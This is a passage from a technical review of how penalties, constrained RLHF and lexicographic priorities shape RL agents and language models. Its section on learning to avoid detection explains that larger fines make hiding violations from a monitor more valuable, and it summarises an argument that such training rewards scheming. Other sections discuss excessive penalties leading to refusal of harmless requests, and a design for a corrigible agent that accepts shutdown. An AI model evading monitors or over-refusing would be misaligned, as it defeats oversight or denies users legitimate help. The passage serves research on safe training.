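A developer who doesn't know g, p or K could set the penalty at a million points. This would work at the optimum if the monitor never made a mistake and the agent could find and follow a perfectly safe policy, but real monitors raise false alarms.

Suppose the camera catches 10% of yard crossings and also wrongly fines 2% of road trips. The robot makes six trips an hour through the yard or four by road, so its average hourly returns are

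- yard: 60 − 0.6F
- road: 40 − 0.08F
- staying parked: 0

The robot scores more by taking the road than the yard if the fine is above 38.5 points, but it scores more on the road than by staying parked only if the fine is below 500. With a fine of 1,000, it would lose 40 points an hour on the road, so its best plan is to stay parked and deliver nothing. The useful range of fines also shrinks as the camera becomes less accurate. If lawful trips are fined as often as unlawful ones, no fine makes lawful delivery the best plan. For a chatbot, the equivalent of staying parked is refusing harmless requests.

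Large penalties can produce excessive caution even without false alarms. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C at higher values, their agents committed substantially fewer violations but learned to earn reward more slowly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested their method on the original version of the robot task, where hitting a hazard doesn't end the run. It was still safer than the alternatives, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. Their theory doesn't cover that version, but they note a related problem in the versions it does cover, which is that the method penalizes every unsafe state equally, so breaking a vase gets the same penalty as hitting a baby.

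One remedy, used by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, is to penalise only runs that exceed an allowance, and to let the agent observe how much of its allowance remains. Other methods adjust the penalty automatically as violations rise or fall.

Rare, large penalties also make learning noisy. If the camera catches one crossing in a hundred, a fine of 340 points is just enough to deter the robot on average. But the camera has a 53% chance of catching none of the crossings in a batch of 64. When that happens, the update reflects only the extra parcels and makes crossing more likely, until a later batch includes a 340-point loss and pushes the policy sharply the other way. *CSPO* warns that large penalty weights can amplify this kind of update variance and make behaviour overly conservative.

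Large penalties also make learning harder for agents that estimate the value of each state. In the 500-step example, the unsafe state is worth −15,120 points, while the whole task can earn at most 100. A 1% error in estimating the unsafe state's value is larger than any difference in task reward that the agent needs to learn. The automatic rule in *ROSARL* can make this worse. If the agent keeps entering a state from which an accident is unavoidable, each penalty lowers the estimated value of that state, which lowers V_min and increases the next penalty. As long as V_max is above zero, the rule does not limit how large the penalty can grow.

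### Learning to avoid detection

The formula F > g / p holds p fixed as a property of the monitor, but an agent may be able to change it. If the robot cuts its chance of being caught from 10% to 5%, its expected fine falls by 0.05F per crossing, which is 2 points with a 40-point fine and 200 points with a 4,000-point fine. The larger fine therefore makes concealment more valuable, unless it has already ended the trespassing.

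Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader version of this argument in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), which is about rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and its results. To the learner, punishment for lying looks the same as punishment for getting caught lying. Because the monitor will miss sufficiently subtle misconduct, Byrnes expects training to reward it, and a capable system to generalise from this and look for chances to misbehave unseen. *Reward Function Design* (2025) repeats the argument and contrasts such rewards with human social instincts, which Byrnes thinks respond partly to a person's own thoughts.

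One reply is that monitoring can improve along with the systems it monitors. A commenter on Byrnes's LessWrong post suggested starting with trustworthy human overseers and using each aligned assistant to help oversee the next, more capable one. Byrnes accepted this as a valid counterargument and revised the post, although he doubts the approach for other reasons.

It is also uncertain which motive training would produce. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* points out that different motivations can lead to behaviour that training rewards. If the monitor caught every attempted violation, a system that dislikes lying and one that only dislikes getting caught would earn the same reward, so the reward alone wouldn't determine which one training produces. Byrnes's case is stronger when violations go undetected during training, because the system that only dislikes getting caught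 can then earn more by lying.

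## Safety as a limit on learning, in Safe RLHF and related methods

To choose a fixed penalty, a developer has to know roughly how much reward a model can gain from a violation. Developers are more likely to know how much harm they would accept, so they can set that amount as a limit and let the training algorithm find the penalty that enforces it.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A *constrained decision problem* has two separate scores, a reward for success at the task and a cost for violations. For a policy π, let J_R(π) be the expected total reward and J_C(π) the expected total cost. The aim is to

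maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. If a harmful answer costs 1 and any other answer costs 0, a limit of 0.05 allows 5% of answers to be harmful.

The usual way to enforce the limit is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight λ that changes during training. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). It then measures the cost and updates the weight:

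new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The step size η determines how fast the weight moves. With a limit of 0.05, a step size of 10 and a starting weight of 1, three updates might go as follows:

| Measured cost | Cost minus limit | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | +1 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | +0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.1 | 2.2 |

The weight rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The weight can settle only where the cost equals the limit, or at zero if the cost would stay below the limit anyway.

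The developer therefore doesn't need to know how much reward a violation would earn. When the delivery robot learned to carry two parcels per trip, the gain from crossing the yard rose from 3.33 to 6.67 points, and a fixed penalty of 4 points no longer deterred it. An adjustable weight would have kept rising until the robot complied. But the weight adjusts only during training, so it can't respond if a finished model later finds a violation that earns more reward.

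### Separate judgements of help and harm

As far as Dai, Pan and colleagues knew, their paper *Safe RLHF* (2023) was the first to combine this method with RLHF. The models they used are small and dated, but later studies still use the paper's design and data.

Dai and colleagues had annotators rank each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so an annotator who has to pick the better answer must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. The annotators also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. They agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

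The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data. Rankings alone give scores with no meaningful zero, so a limit on them would be arbitrary. They therefore also trained the cost model on labels marking answers as safe or unsafe, which pushed the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Safe RLHF also divides the combined update by 1 + λ, so the cost has half the total weight when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 9.

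In each of its three rounds, Safe RLHF collected and labelled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran reinforcement learning. From the second round on, it also added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Annotators judged 53.08% of the starting model Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model's answers to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The new prompts and labels also improved the training data, so the safety limit does not explain all of the improvement.

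### Is an adjustable weight better than a fixed one?

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of the adjustable weight according to GPT-4, which judged the answers. The researchers tried nothing between 2 and 5, so they may have missed a better fixed weight. (They call this baseline "reward shaping", but its cost term isn't a potential-based bonus.)

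A more recent comparison comes from Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*. Han used GRPO to train a model with 2 billion parameters that reads both text and images, and set limits on harmful help and on refusals of legitimate requests. A separate model, Jev, estimated the probability that each answer was harmful or a refusal. Another language model then judged the trained model's answers to about a thousand new adversarial prompts. The results from one run of each kind were:

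| Training | Weight on harm at the end | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 12.2% |
| Harm limit of 20% | 0 | 12.0% |
| Harm limit of 10% | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| Harm limit of 5% | 3.78 | 6.5% |
| Fixed weight | 1.42 | 12.0% |
| Fixed weight | 2 | 8.1% |

With the 10% limit, the weight rose to about 2 and then fell to 1.42. A fixed weight of 2 did about as well as the limit, but a fixed weight of 1.42 did almost nothing. A developer therefore can't reuse the final weight as a fixed weight, because the higher weight earlier in training had already changed the policy.

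The advantage of the limit is that it can find a suitable weight without a series of trial runs, but it didn't always do so. When Han repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the 10% limit reduced harmful answers by 4.6, 5.7 and 0.2 percentage points.

### Limiting how far a reward can rise

A developer can also set limits on the rewards themselves. Because a reward model is only a proxy for answer quality, a higher score can mean worse answers past some point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to stop training near that point. This is also early work, done with GPT-2 trained to continue everyday conversations.

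One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured how well its intent matched. A separate evaluation score, based on measures of text quality and variety, stood in for human judgement. When the researchers maximised either reward alone, this score first rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score peaks the *proxy point*.

They then made staying close to the original model the main objective and required each reward to reach its proxy point. In the version that scored best at the end of training, each reward had to match its proxy point exactly, so its weight could become negative and push it back down if it overshot. This version beat training on a weighted sum of the rewards, even though they had chosen the sum's weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long.

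The method depends on finding the right targets. Setting them 10% higher or lower made the results worse, and because the two rewards were correlated, the best targets for the pair differed from those for each reward alone. To find them, a developer needs some access to the true measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline, with a single reward model based on a language model.

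### A safe average can include unsafe answers

*Safe RLHF-V* later applied safety limits to chatbots that process images, and *SafeDojo* (2026) applied them to robots. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's parameters. Other recent work addresses gaps in what a limit guarantees.

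One gap is that a limit on average cost can still allow unsafe answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this *safety compensation*. They give the example of a model that answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average didn't make it safer.

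Their remedy is to count every negative cost as zero, so that a very safe answer can't offset a harmful one. This reduced the number of unsafe answers. But in the formula behind the method, the measured cost can never fall below the limit of zero, so the weight can only rise. If the model still gives an occasional unsafe answer, the penalty keeps growing and can eventually cause the same excessive caution as a very large fixed penalty.

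*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a limit on every answer is hard to enforce because it must hold for every possible response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the limit on the average for a similar reason, but replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average exceeds the limit. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a limit for each example when fine-tuning a model on sample answers, so the limits cover the training data but not the new answers the model will write later.

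*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) sets each cost to either 0 or 1, which also prevents offsetting. The average cost is then the share of rollouts that violate the rule. But a model could still meet a 5% limit by always giving harmful answers on one topic, if that topic made up 5% of the prompts.

### The limit applies to the measured cost

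The algorithm compares the limit with the cost model's scores, which may be wrong. If the scorer overstates the true rate of violations by b on average, then a weight that settles above zero and below any maximum enforces

true rate = limit − b

Han found a large error of this kind in a scorer built from an open model. The scorer estimated the average probability of refusal on legitimate requests at 18%, when the labelled rate was 2%. With a 16-point overestimate, meeting the 10% limit would have required an impossible true refusal rate of −6%. The weight on refusals therefore kept rising even though the model rarely refused. This pressure against refusing nearly cancelled the effect of the limit on harm. Over three runs, 7.6% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO without limits.

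Correcting the scores with a few hundred labelled answers reduced this to 4.8%. The labels came from the same language model that judged the final answers, which could have made the result look better than it was. However, labels from a different model gave a similar improvement in a related test.

Understating harm is more dangerous than overstating it. If a scorer understated harm by 16 percentage points, a 10% limit would in effect be 26%, and the model would still appear to comply in the training log. Han tested this by lowering Jev's harm and refusal scores without changing the order in which they ranked answers. The weight on harm returned to zero in every run, and 12.2% of answers were harmful, so the limit had no benefit. A test of how well the scorer ranks answers would not have detected the problem.

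The error can also change as the model learns. Han found that the bias in the harm scores shifted during training, so he fitted the correction to answers from throughout a run. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round, but the cost models' accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones fell from 96% in the first round to about 85% in the next two.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic version of the cost limit, then tests the finished model separately for safety. In experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, this method produced safe models with high probability. The statistical margin allows for an unlucky sample of answers, but it can't correct a cost model that scores harmful answers as safe.

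### A weight that swings

Suppose the delivery robot may cross the forbidden yard once an hour on average. The best policy within this limit uses the yard a sixth of the time and earns 43.3 points an hour. But the robot's best plan is to cross on every trip if the weight is below 3.33, and never to cross if it is above 3.33.

A robot that learns quickly will therefore alternate between the yard and the road. When the weight is low, it makes six crossings an hour, five more than the limit, and the weight rises quickly. Once the weight passes 3.33, the robot makes no crossings, one fewer than the limit, and the weight falls slowly. It spends about five hours on the road for every hour using the yard, so it averages about one crossing an hour, which meets the limit. But if the developer stops training while the robot is using the yard, the finished robot will trespass on every trip.

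Real learners change more gradually, but Moskovitz and colleagues note the same gap in the theory. Under suitable assumptions, the averages of the policies and weights over training converge to a solution, but the final policy and weights may not.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) shows that the policy and weight together behave like an oscillator, such as a mass on a spring. The weight accumulates past violations, so it is still high when the policy first complies, and it pushes the policy further than necessary. The paper proposes using a standard engineering controller that also responds to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing.

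Many developers also cap the weight. Han used a maximum of 10, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still relies on the Safe RLHF cost model, sets a maximum too. Once the weight reaches the cap, the safety limit becomes a fixed penalty again, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods had been tested only in experiments, and proves that two new algorithms converge. The model may still break the safety limit before the algorithm converges. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy that runs during training to meet the limits, including those that run only to collect human feedback. This requirement matters most when a system can do real damage while it is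 still learning.

### Whether training can reach a policy that complies

A chatbot can usually meet a limit on harm by refusing everything. Han found that instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful answers to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the legitimate test requests, so Han also limited refusals. With two limits, however, there may be no policy that meets both. If none does, the weights rise without ever bringing the model within both limits.

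Even if a suitable policy exists, training may not reach it in time. In Han's run with a 5% harm limit, the measured rate was still 9% after 80 steps, and the weight was still rising. A 120-step run settled. Han also selected harmful training prompts on which the starting model gave both harmful and harmless answers, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of equally harmful answers, whatever the weight.

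Standard GRPO can also cancel the weight entirely. In Han's setup, the reward for an answer to a harmful request is

1 − (1 + λ)p

where p is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help. Both the differences between rewards in a group and their standard deviation are proportional to 1 + λ, so this factor disappears when GRPO divides one by the other. In three runs the weight rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of answers were harmful, more than the 8.9% without a limit. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising the reward and the cost separately before applying the weights, and Han's 4.8% result used their method.

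Han then tested the corrected method on HADES, a benchmark not used in training that hides harmful requests in altered images. The rate of harmful answers was 12.8%, compared with 28.9% under standard GRPO. That rate is still above the 10% limit used in training, which applied only to the average score on the training prompts.

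## Safety ranked strictly first, in lexicographic reinforcement learning

A developer who limits violations still has to choose the limit, and may not know how safe the system can be. If the limit is too loose, the system can cause avoidable harm. *Lexicographic optimisation* instead ranks the objectives, so that a lower one counts only among options that are equally good on every higher one. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only to order words with the same first letter.

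Suppose policy A is safe with probability 0.990 and earns 10 points on average, while policy B is safe with probability 0.989 and earns 100. A strict order with safety first picks A, and the points never matter. A weighted sum that gives safety a weight w picks A only if

0.990w + 10 > 0.989w + 100

so w must exceed 90,000. If B earned 1,000 points, w would have to exceed 990,000. Any fixed weight fails once the reward is large enough or the difference in safety is small enough.

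A developer can also relax the order with a *tolerance*, which treats policies as equally safe if they are close enough in safety to the safest one. With a tolerance of 0.002, B counts as safe enough, so the algorithm chooses it for its extra 90 points.

### Filtering actions by priority

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give two families of algorithms for learning such policies. One extends Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest Q-value, or estimated return. The agent keeps separate Q-values for each reward and chooses an action as follows:

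1. It starts with all the actions available in the current state.
2. It finds the highest Q-value for the top-ranked reward and drops every action that falls more than a tolerance τ below it.
3. It repeats this for the next reward, using only the actions that remain.
4. After the last reward, it picks at random from whatever is left.

Occasionally it explores with a random action instead, and it does so less and less often as training goes on.

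Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action in the next state. Here, the estimate for a lower-ranked reward is based only on next actions that pass the higher-ranked filters. It therefore excludes task reward that the agent could earn only by being less safe.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions. States and actions must be finite, and rewards must be bounded. Either the agent must discount future rewards or every run must be certain to end. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. τ must be above zero but smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions in the same state.

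The condition on τ is hard to meet, because a developer generally can't know the smallest gap in advance. Read literally, the condition also rules out exact ties, because a tie makes the smallest gap zero. But the task reward is supposed to matter only when actions tie on safety, so the condition makes more sense if it means the smallest gap above zero.

For a tolerance τ of any size, Skalse and colleagues prove the weaker result that, in the long run, the policy's return on the top-ranked reward falls short of the best possible by at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound is larger than τ because the agent can use the tolerance again at every step. With γ at 0.99, a tolerance of 0.002 per decision can lower the return by up to 0.2 over a whole run.

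The other family uses policy gradients. The algorithm improves the top-ranked objective until progress levels off and records the level reached. It then improves the next objective while keeping the higher one within τ of its recorded level. Adjustable penalty weights enforce this limit, as in Safe RLHF, but training determines the limit, so the developer doesn't have to set it. In practice, the algorithm trains all the objectives at once, at different speeds, so that the higher-ranked ones settle first.

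This family keeps the convergence guarantee of the single-reward algorithm it builds on, so if that algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, the same is true of the lexicographic version. Neither family guarantees safety during training.

Each policy-gradient update is still a weighted sum of the updates for the separate objectives. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, object that such methods still trade one objective against another. Their algorithm learns the top-ranked task first, then forbids every action whose value for that task is more than a set tolerance below the best action's. It adds minus infinity to the value of each forbidden action, so no amount of lower-ranked reward can make up the difference. In their experiments on simulated robots, the algorithm respected the priorities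 while learning the lower-ranked tasks. But if it wrongly learns that a dangerous action is nearly optimal for the top-ranked task, that action stays available.

### Tests against methods with limits

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three methods that impose limits. RCPO limits the average cost, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within set bounds, and VaR_AC limits the probability that the cost exceeds a given amount. The researchers ran every algorithm ten times in each of three simulated environments.

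In the first environment, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and incurred a cost when the cart left a safe region. All the methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe behaviour. Of these, lexicographic Q-learning earned the most reward, about as much as standard algorithms that ignored the cost. The two lexicographic policy-gradient methods earned less than RCPO and AproPO because they reduced the cost more aggressively.

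The second was a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on a tenth of its steps. Lexicographic Q-learning was the safest method here but never earned any reward. The lexicographic policy-gradient methods were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned more reward than either.

In the third, a car had to cross a busy junction, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. Every algorithm crashed about as often as a car that drove at random, yet all of them got better at arriving. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" when the top objective is too difficult, because they go on to improve the next one. This is dangerous for a safety signal, because a strict order ranks policies without ever ruling them all out, so a system that can't learn to be safe will still learn to do its task.

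### The axiom that strict priority gives up

Strict priority also has a foundation in decision theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences between gambles can be represented by the average of a single number, called utility, if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
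- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from a 1954 result by Hausner. If preferences satisfy the other three axioms but not necessarily Continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers, and the better of two gambles is the one with the higher average on the first number where their averages differ.

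The paper then adds an axiom called *Safety First*. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. This breaks Continuity. Suppose p is 100 points for certain, q is 10 points for certain and r is the disaster. Any mixture of p and r with a chance of disaster is worse than q, while p alone is better, so no mixture is exactly as good as q.

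If Safety First holds, and Continuity still holds among safe outcomes, utility is a list of exactly two numbers. A safe outcome worth u points has utility (0, u), and the disaster has utility (−1, 0). If an unsafe run earns nothing, policy A averages (−0.010, 10) and policy B averages (−0.011, 100), so A ranks higher because its first number is larger.

To extend this to decisions over time, Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events don't change preferences about the future. They prove that, with discounting and a finite environment, at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. With a limit on average violations, there may be no such policy. For example, when the delivery robot was allowed one yard crossing an hour, its best policy had to mix the two routes.

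These theorems describe a consistent safety-first preference, but they don't show that a developer should have one. If parking is even slightly safer than driving, strict priority keeps the delivery robot parked however valuable its deliveries are, just as an enormous fine did. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. They suggest, for example, using such objectives to keep an AI system confined to a sandbox.

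### Thresholds and the Bellman equation

Developers often want a system to be safe enough and then as useful as possible. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies an order in which every objective except the last has a threshold, and all values above the threshold count as equal. A threshold is an absolute level, such as arriving within 30 minutes, whereas a tolerance is relative to the best possible result, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest route allows.

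Q-learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This works only if the state alone determines the best next action. With thresholds, the best action can also depend on what happened earlier.

Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver whose employer pays road tolls up to a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is $30 and the driver reaches a city where the most scenic road costs $20. A driver who has spent $5 should take that road, and one who has spent $15 shouldn't. The city is the same in both cases, so a learner that observes only the city can't assign it the right value.

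One solution is to include the remaining budget in the state, so that ordinary reinforcement learning works again. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) adds the highest cost so far to the state in a similar way. With several thresholds, a developer also has to find out which ones a policy can meet together. Tercan and Prabhu point out that it is hard to tell whether a combination is impossible or just slow to learn.

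They also found that Q-learning with thresholds or tolerances can fail in a tiny maze. The top-ranked objective is to reach a goal, worth 1 point on arrival, and the lower-ranked one is to avoid a bad tile. The direct route crosses the tile and takes two steps, while a detour around the tile takes four. The agent should take the detour, since that route still reaches the goal.

With γ at 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.990 and the detour 0.970, so the agent accepts the detour only if its tolerance is at least 0.0197. That tolerance also lets the agent bump into the wall on the last square before the goal. Stepping in from there is worth 1, and bumping into the wall is worth 0.99, calculated as if the agent will step in on the next move. Neither move touches the bad tile, so the agent can keep bumping into the wall forever. Preventing this requires a tolerance below 0.01, which is too small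 to allow the detour. A tolerance can allow the detour and prevent the endless bumping only if γ is below about 0.62.

Tercan and Prabhu's fix uses policy gradients, which don't need a Bellman equation for the thresholded order. Their algorithm works on the highest-ranked objective that hasn't reached its threshold. If the update would harm a higher-ranked objective, the algorithm turns the update toward the direction that improves the higher-ranked one. Because real steps aren't infinitely small, an update at exactly 90 degrees to that direction can still reduce the higher-ranked objective, so the algorithm keeps the angle below 90 degrees by a margin the developer chooses.

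If every objective is a smooth, concave function of the parameters, small enough updates provably never reduce the higher-ranked objectives. Neural-network policies don't generally meet this condition. In experiments on small mazes, the method found a policy with a 90% success rate in 7 of 10 training runs when avoiding bad tiles came first, and in 4 of 10 when reaching the goal came first. This is progress on problems that Q-learning failed to solve, but the method is still far from reliable.

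### The tolerance brings trade-offs back

The main objection to strict priority is that a learned policy never optimises the top objective exactly. A developer would need about 83,000 trial runs of each policy for the difference between safety levels of 0.990 and 0.989 to be twice its standard error. With 1,000 runs each, the less safe policy would have fewer accidents more than a third of the time. Estimates this noisy almost never tie, so without a tolerance for small differences, noise would determine which policy is chosen and the task reward would have no influence.

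A tolerance solves this problem but lets the agent trade safety for reward again. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a tolerance of 0.3 leaves two actions after the first filter, and the next objective decides between them. An agent that maximises task reward will accept any loss of safety within the tolerance in exchange for even a tiny gain in reward.

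The size of the tolerance also matters. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), several earlier methods need thresholds that match the scale of the rewards, and setting them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Strict priority was supposed to make this work unnecessary.

One argument for tolerances is that the developer states openly how much safety the system may give up, and a larger reward doesn't increase that amount. With a tolerance of 0.002, no reward can justify a safety level below 0.988. A weighted sum with a safety weight of 100,000 ranks policy A above policy B, but it would rank policy A below a policy that was safe only half the time and earned 50,000 points.

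This is an advantage if the tolerance applies to the whole policy, but a weaker one if it applies to each decision, as in lexicographic Q-learning. In the maze, a tolerance of 0.0197 gives a bound of 0.0197 / (1 − 0.99), or 1.97 points. Reaching the goal is worth less than 1 point, so an agent can stay within the bound without ever reaching the goal.

A reward described as "lexicographic" may not put the primary criteria first, so the exact formula matters. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses the term for a reward that trains a language model to propose scientific ideas. Its checklist has five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. An idea that meets at least four primary items scores the number of primary items it meets. Any other idea scores the number of items it meets on the whole list. As printed, this gives 5 points to an idea that meets every primary item, and 7 to one that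 fails two of them but meets all the secondary items.

### Ordered scores for an agent that accepts correction

A weighted sum can reproduce a strict order if the lower-ranked rewards are bounded and every violation costs at least some minimum amount. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this to design a *corrigible* agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the basic version, an assistant can act without permission, wait for a person's approval or shut itself down. Five scores rate its behaviour, in order of priority:

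1. *Deference* is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or shutting down.
2. *Switch access* falls if the assistant changes the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution* falls if the assistant's action changes how achievable a range of other goals is.
5. *Task success* lies between −B and B.

The assistant maximises the sum of these scores with weights α₁ to α₅, each smaller than the one before. The weights must also satisfy

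α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / c

where c is the smallest loss of caution that the weights have to deter. If B is 10, c is 0.1 and the task has weight 1, then weights of 313, 203, 202 and 201 on the other scores are enough. If c is 0.001, caution needs a weight above 20,000.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and pursues the task only within those limits. The weights work because acting without permission lowers the deference score by two points, which outweighs any possible task gain. But they don't give safety strict priority when the risk is small. With the weights above, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false statement subtracts only 0.4 points on average, and a task gain could outweigh that.

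The proof also assumes exact scores and perfect planning. When a system learns the scores, Nayebi bounds the probability of failure by a constant times the errors in scoring and planning. For the weights above, the constant is about 11 and scoring errors are also multiplied by four, so an error of 0.01 in the total score gives a bound of 44%. Wider gaps between the weights can lower the constant, but larger weights also magnify errors in the individual scores.

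Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but only under very restrictive conditions. The safety margin for caution must exceed 2γ / (1 − γ) times a total that includes all four safety weights. That margin is always smaller than α₄, and the total is always larger than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the assistant gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the current one. The bound also grows quickly. With γ at 0.1, it multiplies the errors by about 1.1 billion over ten rounds. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that the design would work over longer periods, though it doesn't show that the design would fail.

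The design also requires every copy or sub-agent that the assistant creates to inherit the same five scores. The further claim that people benefit on balance assumes that the overseer shuts the assistant down whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and that immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the agent will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps are still possible.

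Nayebi argues that the remaining problem is to learn accurate scores, and suggests existing measures for each score, such as fact-checking for truthfulness. As with Han's limits on harmful answers, the result depends on how accurate the scorer remains on behaviour it hasn't seen.

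## Why the weight of a reward is not its influence

Developers usually train a language model on several weighted rewards, whether they use a penalty, a limit or a priority order. Each reward's influence depends on how the model already behaves, as well as on the weights and any rescaling.

### Three rewards combined in seven ways

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained three small models on maths problems from the Math500 dataset. Two were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, one a base model and the other already tuned to follow instructions. The third was a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion. Fixed rules gave each answer 0 or 1 for accuracy, for brevity and for clear reasoning, and the researchers treated the three objectives as equally important. They tried seven established ways of combining the rewards:

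| Method | How it balances the rewards | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Uses fixed, equal weights | Accuracy soon fell on the instruction-tuned model |
| Dynamic weighting | Changes the weights during training | Accuracy soon fell on the instruction-tuned model |
| GradNorm | Adjusts weights to even out progress | Accuracy soon fell on the Qwen2.5 base model |
| Lagrangian | Maximises accuracy, with targets for the other two | High accuracy but poor brevity and clarity on the Qwen2.5 base model |
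| PAMA | Adapts MGDA (below) to language models | High accuracy but no gain in brevity or clarity on the instruction-tuned model |
| Tchebycheff | Scores an answer by its worst shortfall | Collapsed under a simpler algorithm, kept accuracy higher under GRPO |
| MGDA | Looks for an update that helps every objective | Failed to improve all three on some models |

A short, clear, wrong answer earns two of the three points, so a model can raise its total quickly without solving more problems. With the Lagrangian method, which Safe RLHF also uses, brevity and clarity lagged instead. This may be because their weights started at zero and could rise by at most 0.009 per step, so they needed more than 110 steps to reach 1.

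The Qwen3 model could improve on all three objectives under the same procedures, so the outcome depended on the model as well as the method. Lu and Jiang call the decline of some objectives while others improve *cross-objective interference*. They found that the directions of improvement for different objectives were mostly neutral or mildly helpful to one another, whereas the usual explanation for interference is that a parameter change that helps one objective harms another. None of their rewards was a safety signal, and the models are tiny by current standards, but their explanation doesn't depend on either fact.

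### The covariance law

Suppose the model gives an answer y with probability π(y), and the answer's combined score is s(y). Lu and Jiang consider an ideal small update, which raises the average score without moving far from the current policy. It changes the answer's probability to

π(y) × exp(ηs(y)) / Z

where η is the step size and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a small η, this is approximately

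π(y) × [1 + η(s(y) − average s)]

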